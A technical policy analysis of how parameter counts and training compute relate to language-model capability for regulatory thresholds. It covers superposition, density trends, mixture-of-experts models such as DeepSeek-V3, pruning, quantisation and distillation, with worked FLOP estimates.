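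When a network represents every feature, its loss comes from interference between them. In a network of width d, two feature directions typically overlap by about 1/√d. The loss depends on the square of this overlap, so doubling the width halves the loss for a broad range of feature frequencies.

Liu, Liu and Gore then examined four families of open language models. They treated tokens as features and measured the overlaps between the directions that each model's output layer assigns to them. Language models have vocabularies of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens and widths of a few thousand, so the directions have to overlap. The models were in the strong superposition regime, and both the squared overlaps and the reducible part of the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width.

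The 1/d scaling also fits the best-known scaling law, the "Chinchilla" law of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in which the parameter term falls as N^(−0.34). Developers usually add layers as they add width, so the parameter count N grows roughly as the cube of the width d, and 1/d scales roughly as N^(−1/3).

The match is suggestive, but width can't be the whole explanation. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. If width alone set the loss, the wider model should have been clearly better. Developers normally increase width and depth together, so a fit of loss against width in released models can't separate the effects of the two. The toy network has no stack of layers, and its only task is to reproduce its input, so we can't use it to explain how a model acquires skills.

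It also leaves out the effect of limited training. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a related network that must compress 1,024 features into fewer dimensions. Its loss fell roughly as one over training time, whatever the feature frequencies. Without superposition, the exponent depended on those frequencies and could be as low as 0.09. But language models learn much more slowly than this toy network. The data term in the Chinchilla law falls with an exponent of about 0.28, not 1.

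### From extra features to compute thresholds

One could argue from superposition that size tells a regulator very little:

1. A network represents far more features than it has dimensions.
2. Its capacity is therefore not limited by its size.
3. A small model can therefore be as capable as a large one.
4. A threshold based on size therefore says little about capability.

The evidence for the premise is good, but "size" then shifts from meaning dimensions to meaning parameters. A 70B-class model has about 8,000 dimensions and 70 billion parameters. If it represented 100 million features, it would have about 12,500 features per dimension but still have 700 parameters per feature. Packing features into few dimensions doesn't remove the limits on what parameters can store and compute. It also causes interference, which shrinks as a model gets wider, so on Liu, Liu and Gore's account superposition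 is one reason size matters.

Another problem with the claim about small models is that large models use superposition too. Researchers fitted the scaling laws to real networks, so the constants already include the effect of superposition. If superposition let every model do the work of one ten times its size, the ranking of models would stay the same, and a threshold that legislators had set by looking at existing models would not need to change.

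A threshold would mislead if models differed in how well they use their parameters, or if this changed over time. Superposition by itself gives little reason to expect either, since all four model families that Liu, Liu and Gore examined were in the same regime. But a better training method might exploit superposition more fully in larger models, since just changing the error measure made a 50-neuron toy network compute in superposition.

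### Katta's puzzle

*On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (Katta, 2024) argues that superposition as usually described conflicts with the scaling laws. Katta compares two models with the same training data and the same number of parameters. Model B is twice as wide as model A but has a quarter of the layers. Their parameter counts match because parameters grow with width squared times the number of layers, and 2² × ¼ = 1. Loss depends only weakly on a model's shape, so both models reach about the same loss.

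B has half as many dimensions as A, counted over all layers, so if the two models learned the same features, B must pack twice as many into each dimension. But the limit on packing depends on how rarely the features occur in the training text, which is the same for both models. Katta concludes that either superposition is an incomplete theory of how networks represent features, or features are not universal, meaning that equally good models trained on the same data can learn different ones.

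The conflict arises only if A is already packed close to its limit. Otherwise, B can pack its features more tightly with only a little more interference. Nobody has established how close real models are to the limit. Equally good models may well also learn different features, since networks can find different algorithms even for a task as simple as modular addition. Katta also divides the features among the layers, but a feature that one layer computes can remain available in later ones.

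Katta suggests that models may compress features so that their number grows with the square of the width, or spread features across several layers so that their number grows faster than the number of neurons. Neither explanation would justify dismissing parameter counts, because the puzzle starts from the observation that loss follows the number of parameters and hardly depends on how a developer arranges them.

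### Capability per parameter has risen

Models do differ in how well they use their parameters, and newer ones do better on many tests. Xiao and colleagues measured this in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They used a set of reference models to fit two curves, one for how loss depends on parameters and training tokens, and one for how benchmark scores depend on loss. Read backwards, the curves turn any model's score into an effective parameter size, the number of parameters a reference model would need to match it. They define a model's density as

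ρ = effective parameter size / actual parameter size

A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

Among 29 open models, Meta's Llama-1 of February 2023 had a density below 0.1, while Google's Gemma-2-9B and the Chinese model MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. Xiao and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithm of the highest density at each date and found a slope of 0.0073 per day, which means the highest density doubled about every 95 days (ln 2/0.0073). The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

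That trend describes the best model at each date, not the typical one, and it depends on the choice of benchmarks. *Densing Law of LLMs* acknowledges that some developers optimise for popular benchmarks or include similar material in pretraining, which inflates the scores. Extending the trend is also risky, because a doubling every 3.5 months would compound to more than a thousandfold increase in three years.

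Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise largely to more and better data. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. Training on more data takes more compute, so a compute threshold reflects the gains from added data, while a parameter count does not.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tested whether the law also holds for facts. The test has 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, such as when a little-known museum was founded or what a particular computer scientist works on, and reasoning doesn't help much with them. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then estimated how scores changed with release date among models of the same size. If density for such facts had doubled every 3.5 months, scores should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. They rose by about 0.1, statistically indistinguishable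 from zero.

The same calculation on other benchmarks, with scores that the developers reported, gave very different trends:

| Benchmark | Open models | Variation in scores that size explains | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | 93 | 91% | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 90% | 0.03 points |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 30 | 71% | 0.58 points |
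| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 25 | 69% | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 52% | 1.99 points |

At that rate, models of a given size gain about 24 points on GPQA Diamond per year. The pattern fits the capacity experiments. Developers can find more efficient ways to produce reasoning, but an arbitrary fact still takes the same number of bits to store.

A forum post, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, re-ran an early version of Li's analysis and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the scoring code didn't match the paper. Fixing these problems cut the size estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose true size is not public, from roughly 10 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and the revised paper gives wide ranges instead. But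 the flat trend over time held in every check in the post, including controls for differences between developers. Li also claimed to have falsified the densing law, but the post fairly objects that the result refutes it only for rare facts, which the law was not meant to cover.

### What a regulator can read from a parameter count

For a dense model, the parameter count gives a good estimate of the compute needed to run it, about two operations per parameter for each token. It also limits how many arbitrary facts the model can store. If the main danger were a model's recall of obscure technical details, the count would be a reasonable guide to the worst case, though a model with a search tool can look up what it hasn't stored. The count is a poor guide to reasoning ability, especially when comparing models from different years.

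The figure of a billion parameters in one of the AI Act's recitals illustrates this. At 3.6 bits each, a billion parameters can store about 450 megabytes, the same as in 2023. But on the benchmarks Xiao and colleagues used, a billion-parameter model with the density of Llama-1, released in 2023, would have matched a reference model with fewer than 100 million parameters. With the density of Gemma-2-9B, released in 2024, it would have matched one with about 3 billion.

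## Sparse models and low-precision arithmetic

Unlike a dense model, a sparse model uses only some of its parameters, called active parameters, for each token. It can have 30 times as many parameters in total. The usual sparse design is the mixture of experts. It replaces the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, normally about two thirds of the layer's parameters, with many smaller networks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them.

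### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Most of its layers have 256 experts and use eight of them for each token, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the calculation:

1. The layer has a list u of 7,168 numbers for the token.
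2. The router has a direction eᵢ for each expert i. It multiplies u and eᵢ entry by entry, adds up the products, and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1.
3. The router keeps the eight highest scores and divides each by their total, which gives eight weights gᵢ that add up to 1.
4. The eight chosen experts and the shared expert each process u. The other 248 do nothing.
5. The layer adds the results to the original list:

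u′ = u + shared(u) + Σ gᵢ × expertᵢ(u)

Routers tend to overuse a few experts, which leaves the rest idle and badly trained. DeepSeek counters this with an adjustable bonus that the router adds to each expert's score when it picks the top eight. After every training step, the training program lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones. The choice of experts can be much cruder than matching tokens to subject specialists. In the first three layers of DeepSeek's later V4 models, a fixed function of the token's identity picks the experts.

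Nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters are in its experts. Based on the layer sizes in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025), each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. The model has 257 experts in each of 58 layers, and together they hold about 656 billion of its 671 billion parameters. Each token uses nine experts per layer, or about 23 billion parameters in total. Attention and the other parts used for every token bring the active parameters to 37 billion.

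The model uses only its active parameters to process each token, but whoever runs it must keep all 671 billion parameters in memory, because the next token may be routed to any of the experts. At one byte per parameter, that takes 671 gigabytes, compared with 37 for a dense model that does the same amount of computation per token.

### The training compute of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula C ≈ 6ND counts six operations for each parameter that processes a token. An expert that the router skips performs none of them for that token, so N has to be the number of active parameters:

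6 × (37×10^9) × (14.8×10^12) ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Using total parameters in the same formula would give about 6.0×10^25, six times the threshold.

The hardware figures confirm the lower number. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100, 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. To perform 3.3×10^24 operations in that time, each chip had to average about 343 trillion per second, or 35% of the peak. To perform 6.0×10^25, each chip would have had to average 6,200 trillion per second, three times its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit.

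The table shows the results of both calculations for later open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), with the dense Llama 3.1 405B for comparison. The figures for DeepSeek's V4 models come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and those for Moonshot AI's K2 from *Kimi K2* (2025).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP from active parameters | FLOP if one used the total |
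|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8×10^25 | 3.8×10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10^24 | 6.0×10^25 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0×10^24 | 9.3×10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5×10^24 | 5.5×10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7×10^24 | 3.2×10^26 |

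DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes out 3% below 10^25, which is too close for this formula to show whether the true figure is also below it. The formula leaves out the compute used for attention over long texts, and DeepSeek trained the model on sequences of up to a million tokens. It also leaves out post-training, for which DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models and then had V4-Pro learn from them.

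Moonshot's Kimi K3, an even larger open-weight model, followed in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active parameters, according to its model card, and its router selects 16 of 896 experts. A model with that many active parameters passes 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion training tokens, only slightly more than Kimi K2 was trained on.

The French company Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion total parameters, of which 49 billion are active. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported that training took about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Assuming a 16-bit peak of about 2,500 trillion FLOP per second per chip and 35% utilisation, a rough estimate of the training compute is 1.8×10^25 FLOP. Utilisation would have to be below 20% for the model to stay under the EU's threshold.

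### How much compute sparsity saves

A model with 37 billion active parameters and 671 billion in total should perform better than a dense model with 37 billion, since it can store more. It should perform worse than a dense model with 671 billion, because it does far less computation per token and each of its routed experts is trained on only about one token in 32. Researchers have tried to estimate where such models fall between the two.

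Clark and colleagues (2022) introduced an "effective parameter count", the size of the dense model that would reach the same loss. They added E experts to dense models of size N, trained them all on the same number of tokens, and fitted

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

where a and b are negative and c is positive. (Their full version also limits the benefit of very large numbers of experts.) Setting this equal to the loss of a dense model, for which E = 1, gives the effective size:

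N_eff = N^(1 + (c/a) log E) × E^(b/a)

The factor E^(b/a) grows with the number of experts. But c/a is negative, so the exponent on N is below 1, and the predicted advantage over a dense model shrinks as N increases and eventually disappears. Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) attributed this decline partly to the earlier work's use of a fixed number of training tokens and a fixed expert size. But when they varied both, sparse models beat dense ones at every compute budget.

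In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked how sparse a model should be for a given amount of training compute. They defined sparsity as the share of experts that a token doesn't use. When they let total parameters grow freely, the loss kept falling as sparsity rose. The best models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so they used less compute per token and could be trained on more tokens.

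With a fixed total, which is the realistic case when memory is limited, there is a best level of sparsity. Beyond it, the model has too few active parameters. The best level rises towards 1 for larger models. Their formula extends the usual scaling law by two terms:

L(N, D, S) = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e

As the model becomes sparser, the third term shrinks, because the fitted λ is negative, and the fourth term grows. If δ and γ are equal, the fourth term is d divided by a power of the number of active parameters, N(1 − S), so it acts as a penalty for doing too little computation per token.

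A regulator would want to know how much compute this saves. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models to find out. They define efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute a sparse model needs. It depends on three things: the activation ratio A (the share of experts that process a token, including shared ones), the granularity G (twice the model's width divided by the width of an expert, so a higher G means smaller experts), and the compute budget C. The fitted formula is

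EL = Â^(a + d log C + β log G + γ (log G)²)

with a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, β = −0.117 and γ = 0.0167. Â is A plus about 0.016. The coefficients reproduce the published results if the logarithm of C is to base 10 and that of G to base 2. The best granularity is then about 11, close to the 12 that Tian and colleagues observed. At that granularity and a budget of 10^22 FLOP, the formula gives these savings:

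| Activation ratio | Efficiency leverage |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2.4 |
| 12.5% | 3.6 |
| 6.25% | 5.2 |
| 3.1% | 7.2 |
| 1.6% | 9.4 |
| 0.8% | 11 |

Each row has twice as many experts as the one above and so needs about twice the memory, but the savings grow by less each time. The constant 0.016 in Â limits the savings to about 14 at this budget, however many experts the developer adds. But because d is negative, the same design saves more at larger budgets.

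Tian and colleagues tested the prediction with a model of 0.85 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters. With about a seventh of the compute, it reached a slightly lower loss and slightly better benchmark scores than a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. The total parameter count therefore overstates the model's dense equivalent by a factor of nearly three, and the active count understates it by a factor of about seven.

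Part of this saving disappears on real hardware, because chips have to exchange data whenever a token's experts are on different machines. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) again found that the sparsest design in the range studied had the lowest loss for a given number of operations, but that design was also the slowest to run, at 1.7 times the cost per operation. A developer who cares about cost may therefore choose a much less sparse design than the one that gives the most capability per FLOP.

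### Knowledge and reasoning

Extra experts help most with remembering facts. Allen-Zhu and Li, who measured storage with invented biographies, also tested a model with 32 experts that used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token. A dense model with the same total number of parameters stored only 1.3 times as much, so storage follows total parameters fairly closely.

Jelassi and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Abnar and colleagues, found that memorisation kept improving as they added experts, while performance on complex reasoning levelled off below that of dense models with the same total number of parameters. Abnar and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss and found that sparsity made no difference on most kinds of task, including world knowledge, but that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. They suspect that these models do too little computation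 per token for such tasks. Letting models write out intermediate steps, which adds computation, helped sparse models more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters.

DeepSeek's two V4 models show a similar split. V4-Pro has 5.6 times as many total parameters as V4-Flash and 3.8 times as many active ones. Before post-training, V4-Pro scored 55 and V4-Flash 30 on one test of short factual questions, and 63 and 34 on another. The scores were much closer on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks (87.5 and 86.9), and on grade-school mathematics (92.6 and 90.8). Scores near 90 leave little room for a gap, however, and V4-Pro led by seven points on harder mathematics. After post-training, V4-Flash came close to V4-Pro on reasoning when given more tokens for thinking, but still trailed on knowledge and the more difficult agent tasks.

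These two models differ in both total and active parameters, so the comparison can't separate the two effects, but it fits the other evidence. Total parameters are the better guide to dangers that depend on recalling obscure facts, while active parameters and thinking time matter more for dangers that depend on working through a problem.

### Pruning

Developers can also make a model sparse by pruning it, which means setting individual parameters to zero, usually those closest to zero already. A pruned model skips the same parameters for every token, whereas a mixture of experts skips different ones each time. Frantar and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, pruned language and vision models gradually during training and fitted

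L(S, N, D) = (a_S (1 − S)^(b_S) + c_S) × (1/N)^(b_N) + (a_D/D)^(b_D) + c

Here S is the share of parameters that are zero and N is the number that remain. For a given N, a higher S lowers the loss, because the developer selects the N survivors from a larger pool. A pruned model with N remaining parameters matches a dense one of size

N × ((a_S + c_S) / (a_S (1 − S)^(b_S) + c_S))^(1/b_N)

This multiplier doesn't depend on N, so pruning helps small and large models by the same factor. It also has a ceiling, because c_S remains as S approaches 1. Frantar and colleagues found that the best level of sparsity rises with the amount of training data.

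Pruning saves little training compute. The model starts out dense and performs the full number of operations until pruning sets some of its parameters to zero. Even then, ordinary chips multiply by zero as slowly as by any other number, unless the zeros follow a pattern that the hardware can exploit, such as two in every four. A model that has lost half its parameters this way may be almost as capable as before, and its training compute is still close to that of the dense original.

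### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantisation keeps all the parameters but stores each one less precisely. Developers long trained models with 16 or 32 bits per number. Four bits allow only 16 values, so in the usual 4-bit format each block of 32 parameters shares a scale. The format stores each parameter as that scale times 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. If the scale is 1/64, a parameter of 0.05 equals 3.2 units, which rounds to 3, so the model stores 0.047. Counting the shared scale, the format uses 4.25 bits per parameter. DeepSeek uses it for V4-Pro's routed experts, which reduces the whole model from 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits to about 0.9 terabytes.

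Rounding a model's parameters to 8 bits does almost no harm. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, even models that were full of facts, at 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, lost practically nothing. Rounding to 4 bits cut that to about 0.7 bits, so a gigabyte of 4-bit parameters holds less knowledge than a gigabyte of 8-bit ones, although it contains twice as many parameters. Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter is also close to the most that a 4-bit number can store. But a model that is far from full has more unused capacity to lose.

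Developers can also reduce the damage by training the model so that its parameters still work after rounding. In this method, called quantisation-aware training, which DeepSeek used for V4 and Moonshot for Kimi K3, the training program keeps a precise copy of every parameter. At each step it runs the model with the parameters rounded to 4 bits, then applies the correction to the precise copy.

Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, treat low precision during training as a loss of parameters. If a developer trains a model of N parameters with P bits for each, its effective size is

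N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

where γ is a constant that they estimate from training runs. The full formula has similar factors for the precision of the activations and of the values that attention stores. N_eff then takes the place of N in the ordinary scaling law. If γ were 2.7, for example, a model would keep 99.7% of its effective parameters at 16 bits, 95% at 8 bits and 77% at 4 bits.

Rounding after training has a different effect, which Kumar and colleagues describe as an addition to the loss:

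δ = C_T × (D^(γ_D) / N^(γ_N)) × e^(−P/γ_post)

The damage grows with the number of training tokens D and shrinks with the number of parameters N. A small model trained on a lot of text stores more in each parameter, so it loses more when a user compresses it. Beyond some point, extra training data would make the compressed model worse. Kumar and colleagues fitted these formulas to 465 training runs, with models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the constants may not hold for models a thousand times larger. The evidence from large models is encouraging for low precision. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, after tests on smaller models in which the loss stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit training.

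A count of operations ignores precision altogether. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers is one operation, and so is multiplying two 16-bit numbers. Since chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, a developer who switches to 8 bits can do up to twice as many operations on the same chips in the same time. This makes training cheaper but doesn't help a developer stay under a compute threshold, because the extra operations all count. Each of them also achieves slightly less than it would at 16 bits. (Current chips gain nothing further from combining 4-bit parameters with 8-bit activations, though *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that future ones could be a third more efficient.)

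Precision matters when estimating compute from hardware. DeepSeek-V3's training ran at 343 trillion operations per second on each chip, which is 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak but 17% of its 8-bit peak. An outsider who assumed 35% of the 8-bit peak would get twice the true figure.

### How far this shifts a compute threshold

Low precision mostly changes the cost of a FLOP, and pruning mostly changes the parameter count. Mixture of experts also changes how much capability a developer gets from each FLOP, by enough to matter for a threshold. DeepSeek-V3 has an activation ratio of 3.5% and a granularity of 7. At its training budget, Tian and colleagues' formula gives a leverage of about 12, meaning that a dense model would need about 12 times the compute to reach the same loss. That is about 3.9×10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The 12 is very uncertain, because the formula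 is based on training budgets ten thousand times smaller. But any leverage above about three would put the dense equivalent over the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and Tian and colleagues measured a leverage of seven in a much smaller model. Two models of similar quality can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold just because one of them is sparse.

Sparsity is unlikely to keep shifting the threshold at this rate. The activation ratio is already about 2% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3. At 10^22 FLOP and the best granularity, the formula gives a leverage of 8.6 at that ratio and a maximum of 14, so adding more experts could raise leverage by a factor of at most 1.7. Larger budgets and better routing could add more. Kimi reports that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its compute as K2, but that figure includes gains from new forms of attention and better training data, which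 the limit on sparsity doesn't apply to.

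## Distillation: training a small model on a larger model's outputs

A sparse model needs less compute than a dense one to reach the same quality, but its developer still has to train it on trillions of tokens. Distillation lets a developer reuse the training that went into one model, the teacher, by training another model, the student, on the teacher's outputs. Students are usually smaller and cheaper to run, and AI companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper versions for customers. This complicates compute thresholds because most of the compute behind a student may have gone into its teacher.

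### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In ordinary pretraining, the only feedback the network gets at each position is the token that came next. After "She poured herself a cup of", that might be "tea". The loss is then −log q(tea), where q(tea) is the probability the network gave to "tea". The example doesn't show that "coffee" would also have been reasonable and "gravel" would not.

A good teacher might give "tea" a 50% probability as the next word, "coffee" 35% and "gravel" practically nothing, and a student trained to match those probabilities receives all three in a single example. A student learning from raw text would need about 2,300 examples of the same context to estimate the 35% for "coffee" to within about one percentage point. The teacher's estimate may be off, but it is much less noisy than one observed word. This is only one explanation of why distillation works. *Distillation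 Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) lists several others and notes that researchers haven't agreed on one.

The calculation starts from the scores zₐ that a model computes for every token a in its vocabulary before turning them into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a temperature τ adjusts how evenly the probabilities spread:

pₐ(τ) = exp(zₐ/τ) / Σ_b exp(z_b/τ)

The distillation loss compares the teacher's probabilities p with the student's probabilities q at the same temperature:

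L = −τ² Σₐ pₐ(τ) log qₐ(τ)

The loss is lowest when q equals p. Suppose the teacher's scores for three tokens are 10, 5 and 2. At τ = 1 the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.03%, so the student learns little about the two unlikely tokens. At τ = 4 they are 70%, 20% and 10%, so the student learns much more about how the teacher ranks those two. A higher temperature weakens the training signal by a factor of roughly τ², which the factor in front of the loss offsets. Developers can also mix this loss with the ordinary one. For language models, neither raising the temperature nor mixing the losses seems to help much. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at τ = 1, and pure distillation did about as well as the best mixture.

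### Training on text that the teacher writes

In the other main form, the teacher generates answers to a set of prompts, and the developer fine-tunes the student on them with the ordinary loss. The student isn't trained on the teacher's full probabilities, but the developer needs only the teacher's text, which is all that paying customers of a proprietary model normally receive.

Such text can still contain much more information than a raw label. A set of mathematics problems may come with only final answers, each a few tokens long. A teacher's worked solution can run to thousands of tokens, and the student can learn from every step. Where the final answer can be checked automatically, the developer can also discard solutions that reach the wrong one.

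In this form of distillation, the student trains only on text the teacher would write, so its training doesn't cover how to continue after a mistake of its own. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text while the teacher assigns probabilities to each token. The usual loss is Σₐ qₐ log(qₐ/pₐ), where qₐ and pₐ are the probabilities that the student and teacher give token a. It heavily penalises tokens that are likely under the student but unlikely under the teacher. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which typically gives a single score for a whole attempt. Feedback on every token makes training much faster. For the small models in its Qwen3 family, Alibaba reported better results than with reinforcement learning, using about a tenth of the chip-hours. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics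 problems, one student scored 55.0% after training on fixed teacher outputs and 74.4% after on-policy distillation.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues measured what distillation saves in pretraining when the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In one set of runs, they distilled six teachers into students of many sizes at several compute budgets. In another, they held the student fixed and varied how the teacher's compute was split between parameters and data.

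A teacher's size and training data turned out to matter only through the teacher's own loss. Two teachers with the same loss produced equally good students even if one was much larger. The fitted law predicts the student's loss L_S to within about 1%:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S and D_S are the student's parameters and training tokens, and L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants. The last factor has the form of the usual scaling law and shrinks as the student gets more parameters or data, so a very large student trained for very long ends up with its teacher's loss. (Read literally, the formula never lets a student beat its teacher, though a few students in the experiments did.)

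The two factors in the middle produce the capacity gap, in which a stronger teacher makes a worse student. Both grow as the teacher's loss falls, because a stronger teacher is harder for the student to match. Improving the teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. The student improves until the growing mismatch outweighs the benefit of a better teacher. An earlier paper, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), looked for a rule that gives the best teacher size for a given student size. Busbridge and colleagues treat size as a special case, because what matters is how well each model learns, which depends on its training data as well as its parameters.

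Whether distillation saves compute depends on who pays for the teacher. With the usual approximations, the total is

C ≈ 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T

where N_T and D_T are the teacher's parameters and training tokens. The first term is the student's training. The second is the cost of running the teacher over the student's data, at two operations per parameter, and the third is the teacher's own training.

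If the teacher already exists and the compute used to run it is not counted, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute or data, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that, ordinary training catches up, because the teacher models some of the data incorrectly. If a developer has to train the teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training always gives a better model. Busbridge and colleagues remark that this is unsurprising, since otherwise learning from an intermediary would beat learning directly from the data with the same total compute. Distillation is therefore worthwhile when the teacher is also used as a product or to train other students.

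### The DeepSeek-R1 students and what followed

These results concern pretraining loss, but the experiment that made distillation a political subject was about reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had built from DeepSeek-V3 with large-scale reinforcement learning, along with six smaller dense models distilled from R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company made the smaller models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples, going over the data two or three times. It did not apply reinforcement learning to the smaller models.

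DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, which it had used for one of its distilled models. On AIME 2024, the distilled model scored 72.6% and the one trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, the scores were 62.1% and 55.0%. Training on the larger model's reasoning evidently taught the small model much that it hadn't learned through its own trial and error.

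Later work with better reinforcement learning casts some doubt on that conclusion. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the R1-distilled Qwen2.5-32B with a version of the same base model trained by DAPO, a 2025 reinforcement learning method. The DAPO model averaged 93.6% on the reasoning tests, and the distilled model averaged 91.4%. Scores this high leave little room for a difference, and the tests were clearly easier than AIME. Still, the result suggests that DeepSeek's comparison depended partly on how well DeepSeek had tuned reinforcement learning for a small model.

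By 2026, the leading developers mostly combined the two methods. Hugging Face's survey describes developers making several copies of one base model, using reinforcement learning to turn each into a specialist in, say, mathematics or coding, and then distilling all the specialists into a single model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek-V4 were each distilled from more than ten such specialists. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), learns from its own earlier checkpoints to recover skills that later stages of training had weakened. In these cases the teachers are usually no bigger than the student, and distillation has become an ordinary step in training large models rather than a way to make smaller ones. The compute used to train the specialists is therefore part of the compute used to produce the final model.

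### A compute account for one student

How much compute went into the 32-billion-parameter R1 student? The answer requires a few assumptions. Suppose the average sample was 5,000 tokens long, which makes 4 billion tokens, and DeepSeek went over them three times. Fine-tuning then took

6 × (32×10^9) × (4×10^9) × 3 ≈ 2.3×10^21 FLOP

Even if every sample had filled the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, the figure would be only 1.5×10^22.

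R1 has the same 37 billion active parameters as DeepSeek-V3, so writing the samples took

2 × (37×10^9) × (4×10^9) ≈ 3.0×10^20 FLOP

Discarded drafts would add to this. If DeepSeek kept one draft in four, the cost would be 1.2×10^21.

Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, puts the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, R1's precursor, at a fifth of that, and the table uses the same share for R1. Alibaba had already pretrained the student, Qwen2.5, on up to 18 trillion tokens, which for 32 billion parameters comes to about 3.5×10^24 FLOP.

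| Item | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student | 2.3×10^21 | 2.3×10^21 |
| Writing the samples | 3.0×10^20 | 2.6×10^21 |
| Pretraining the teacher | 3.3×10^24 | 3.3×10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning for the teacher | 6.6×10^23 | 3.9×10^24 |
| Pretraining the student's base model | 3.5×10^24 | 7.4×10^24 |

The total is about 3,200 times the compute used for fine-tuning alone. It is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP only because this teacher took relatively little compute to train. If the teacher had taken 10^26 FLOP to train, the first row would be the same, but the total would be well above the threshold.

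Adding the teacher's compute to the student's raises another problem, because DeepSeek made six students from the same 800,000 samples and also offered R1 itself to users. Adding the teacher's full compute to each student's total counts the same operations six times. Dividing it by six gives about 6.6×10^23 FLOP each, but then a student's compute would depend on how many other students were trained on the same samples.

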